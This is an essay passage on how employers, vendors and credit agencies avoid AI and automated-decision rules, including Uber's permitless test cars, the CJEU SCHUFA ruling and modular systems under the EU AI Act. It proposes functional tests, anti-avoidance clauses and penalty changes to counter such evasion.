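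The city would need a second source of information to find employers that never register, and vendors are the obvious one because they know their customers. Local Law 144 places duties only on employers, partly because a city has little power over software companies elsewhere. A state or national law could require vendors to report which employers use their scoring tools, much as employers and workers both report wages to tax authorities.

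### Uber's test cars

An employer can avoid Local Law 144 by giving people a larger role in its decisions. Uber made a similar argument in December 2016, when it started carrying passengers in San Francisco in Volvos that it promoted as self-driving. It had no state permit for testing autonomous vehicles and said that it did not need one because each car had a trained operator in the driver's seat.

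California defined an autonomous vehicle as one with technology that can drive without "active physical control or monitoring" by a person. Anthony Levandowski, who ran Uber's self-driving programme, argued that the company's Volvos did not meet this definition because a person had to watch them at all times. In *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco*, he compared them with Tesla's Autopilot, which thousands of local drivers used without a permit. He said the Department of Motor Vehicles had never explained the difference, and denied that Uber was exploiting a loophole.

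On the day of the launch, the department ordered Uber to stop, as Fortune's *California Tells Uber to Halt Its Fleet of Self-Driving Cars* (2016) reported. In a letter quoted in Transport Topics' *California DMV Calls Uber's San Francisco Self-Driving Cars Illegal*, the department's chief counsel wrote that the launch would have been allowed with a permit. The two sides already knew each other's arguments. According to The Drive's *Emails Show Uber Argued With CA DMV for Months*, the chief counsel had seen a video of one of the cars in September and asked whether it was driving itself. Levandowski replied that the driver had been in control, and described the visible hardware as "cool safety equipment".

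When Uber carried on, the department revoked the cars' registrations because they were not marked as test vehicles, and offered to help the company get a permit. Uber declined and looked for somewhere else to run the cars.

Levandowski's comparison with Tesla was fair, because the law should have a reason for treating two cars differently if both need constant watching. One possible reason is that Uber was developing a car that would eventually need no driver, while Tesla was selling help for drivers. Uber also read the definition too narrowly. Companies put a person in a test car because they can't yet trust it alone. If needing that person took the car outside the law, a company would need a testing permit only when it had almost finished testing.

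California never had to prove in court that Uber's cars were autonomous. Uber could not use the cars without registrations, which the Department of Motor Vehicles controlled, so it had to sue, apply for a permit or leave. In practice, the cars counted as autonomous until Uber proved otherwise. New York's agency has no comparable power over employers, who can keep using a hiring tool until somebody proves that the law covers it.

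### Credit scores that banks follow

A firm can also point to a human decision made at another firm. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay a loan. Lenders buy the scores and decide whether to lend, so SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions.

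The EU's Court of Justice rejected this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the *SCHUFA* case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. The regional data protection authority took no action, and she went to a Wiesbaden court, which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

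The CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when the score plays a "determining role" in whether somebody gets credit. According to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The CJEU gave two main reasons for looking past the bank's signature:

- If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, agencies could circumvent Article 22 by describing their scores as mere preparation.
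- The applicant could not get an explanation from anyone. The agency would not owe her one, and the bank would not know how the score worked.

The second reason also applies to the city's position with the benefits tool. The ruling puts the duty to explain on the party that knows the answer. It also seriously affects credit agencies, because Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

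The ruling is narrower than it may look. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how heavily lenders draw on the scores. Another agency could say that its customers treat its scores as one factor among many, and an applicant, who can't see how the bank decides, couldn't disprove it. Courts could address this by presuming that a score a firm supplies for use in decisions about individuals plays a determining role until the lender produces figures showing how often its staff depart from it.

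For the benefits tool, a claimant would also have to persuade a court that a fraud check itself significantly affects them, even before anyone stops a payment.

### Splitting a system into parts

Splitting a system into several programs can also obscure which one is responsible for a decision. The vendor could divide the benefits tool into three programs. The first turns claims into data, the second uses the old weights to give each claim a "completeness index", and the third sorts the queue by that index. The vendor could describe each program as performing a procedural or preparatory task, which are two of the four grounds for exemption from the AI Act's high-risk category. Together, the programs would still send the same families to the fraud team.

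The European Commission anticipates this in its draft guidelines of May 2026. If several AI systems work together and their joint outputs "materially influence an individual decision", the draft treats them as one system, and a part that would be exempt alone loses its exemption. The law firm William Fry reads the passage as aimed directly at modular and agentic systems. The city could divide its language-model assistant into three agents, one to read claims, one to send emails and one to suspend payments. No single agent would decide who deserves benefits, but together they could cause a family to lose its income.

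Genuinely separable parts, such as a program that only turns paper forms into text, can stay exempt. The draft is less clear about agents. One paragraph counts linked agents as a single system only if together they serve a high-risk purpose. A later paragraph denies the exemption to any system that belongs to "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating that condition. Read literally, it would deny the exemption even to a calendar program that an agent uses to book appointments. The final version should repeat the condition in the later paragraph.

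The rule also has two gaps. First, it joins only parts that are AI systems, so the vendor of the completeness index could still argue that a fixed formula is ordinary software, which would reopen the dispute over "infers". Second, if three firms supply the three programs, it may be unclear who the provider is. It could well be the city, which knows least about the programs but gave them a new, high-risk purpose by connecting them. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how responsibilities pass along the supply chain. They should at least require each supplier to hand over what it knows about its own part.

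A city can split the work as well as the software, by paying a contractor to run the fraud checks. The draft covers this too, because many of the listed uses include systems used "on behalf of" a public authority, which includes contractors doing delegated work. An accounting firm that is legally required to screen its clients for money laundering is acting for itself, not on behalf of the police, so its system does not fall under the law enforcement uses.

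### Tests of what a system does

These ways of avoiding classification all depend on descriptions, so one remedy is to look at what happens in practice. The Commission moves toward this by refusing to accept a bare disclaimer of high-risk uses, and an inspector could go further by running an experiment.

| The firm's argument | What an inspector could test |
|---|---|
| The score is only one factor | Whether staff decide differently when they can't see the score |
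| A person is watching | How often that person steps in, and what the system would have done otherwise |
| Each part is harmless | Whether decisions change when a part is switched off |

Suppose a bank's loan officers refuse 196 of 200 applicants whose scores fall below its usual limit. The bank says that its officers agree with the scores because the scores are good. The rate of agreement alone can't show whether this is true, so an inspector gives the same 200 files to other officers without the scores. If they refuse 190, the bank is probably right. If they refuse 110, the score seems to account for most of the other 86 refusals, and the bank's officers are adding little.

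Functional tests can mislead. If two parts of a system produce the same warning, switching off one changes nothing, even though switching off both would change a great deal. Officers who know they are in an experiment may also take more care than usual. And a firm needs to know its duties before it has any decisions to study, so a functional test works better as a check on a claim of exemption than as the definition.

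### Anti-avoidance clauses and penalties

Tax laws often let officials disregard an arrangement made mainly to avoid tax. A similar clause for scoring tools might read: "An authority may disregard a change in a system's description, structure or supplier if the change leaves the risk to claimants substantially the same and one of its main purposes was to avoid this law."

An inspector can test the first condition by running old claims through both versions of the tool. The second condition, motive, is harder to prove because engineers often split programs for good reasons and firms rarely record improper ones. The law could ignore motive when the only consequence is that the tool returns to its previous category. An innocent vendor would lose little, since it recently had the same duties. Motive should matter for fines, where the rule of lenity would also lead courts to read a vague clause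 in the firm's favor.

The clause compares a new version with an old one, so it does not cover a product that its vendor designed from the start to fall outside the law. It also would not easily reach a developer that stops training a model just below a compute threshold. Lawmakers have to address those cases in the definition or let the regulator designate individual systems.

Under the AI Act, a regulator can impose an immediate fine for misclassification only if it proves that the provider meant to circumvent the rules, so the penalty deters less when intent is hard to prove. If the regulator discovers 15% of wrong classifications and can prove intent in a third of them, the chance of a fine is 5%. For the benefits vendor, evasion would then cost 5,000 euros at the start, an average of 4,500 for complying late and an average of 10,000 in fines. The total of 19,500 euros is less than the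 cost of complying from the start, so the vendor evades, even though a 15% chance of detection was enough to deter it when every discovery led to a fine. The fine would have to exceed 410,000 euros to deter the vendor.

The regulator could change the question on its form instead of increasing the fine. A vendor that ticks "not an AI system" can later say that it misunderstood the definition. The form could instead ask whether anyone fitted any of the system's weights to data, and who chose the others. A vendor that knows about the statistical fit and answers no has made a false statement of fact, however a court later interprets "infers". This would not work against a vendor that never returns the form, so failing to return it needs a separate penalty that requires no proof of intent.

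### When avoidance reduces risk

Some firms escape a rule by doing what lawmakers hoped they would do. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. This is not evasion, because the tools no longer affect those applicants. The researchers think the law is most likely to do good by making employers consider whether they need such tools. A lender whose officers begin to weigh other evidence seriously likewise gives applicants much of the protection Article 22 was meant to provide.

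A law that treated every move out of the AI category as evasion would discourage such changes. The benefits vendor has a good reason to spend 10,000 euros replacing the fitted weights if that frees it from 30,000 euros of duties, but if the duties apply either way, it will keep the old weights and save the money.

Regulators should therefore relax a system's duties when its risk falls. For example, a vendor could test its original and new tools on the same old claims and show that the share of honest claimants wrongly flagged fell from 8% to 3%. The regulator could then release the new tool from some duties, but refuse if the figure were still 8%. The vendor should pay for the comparison because it gains from the release and may already have the old files.

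The comparison is harder when people replace the software. An employer that drops a biased tool may hand its applications to recruiters who are more biased, and Local Law 144 doesn't require figures on human decisions. Wright and colleagues recommend that employers also report on the alternative. Without that information, a regulator can count the firms that gave up their tools but can't tell whether applicants are better off.

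Avoiding classification can also move a risk without reducing it. Uber took its test cars out of San Francisco and looked for another place to run them. The employer that protected its New York applicants kept using the same tools for everyone else.
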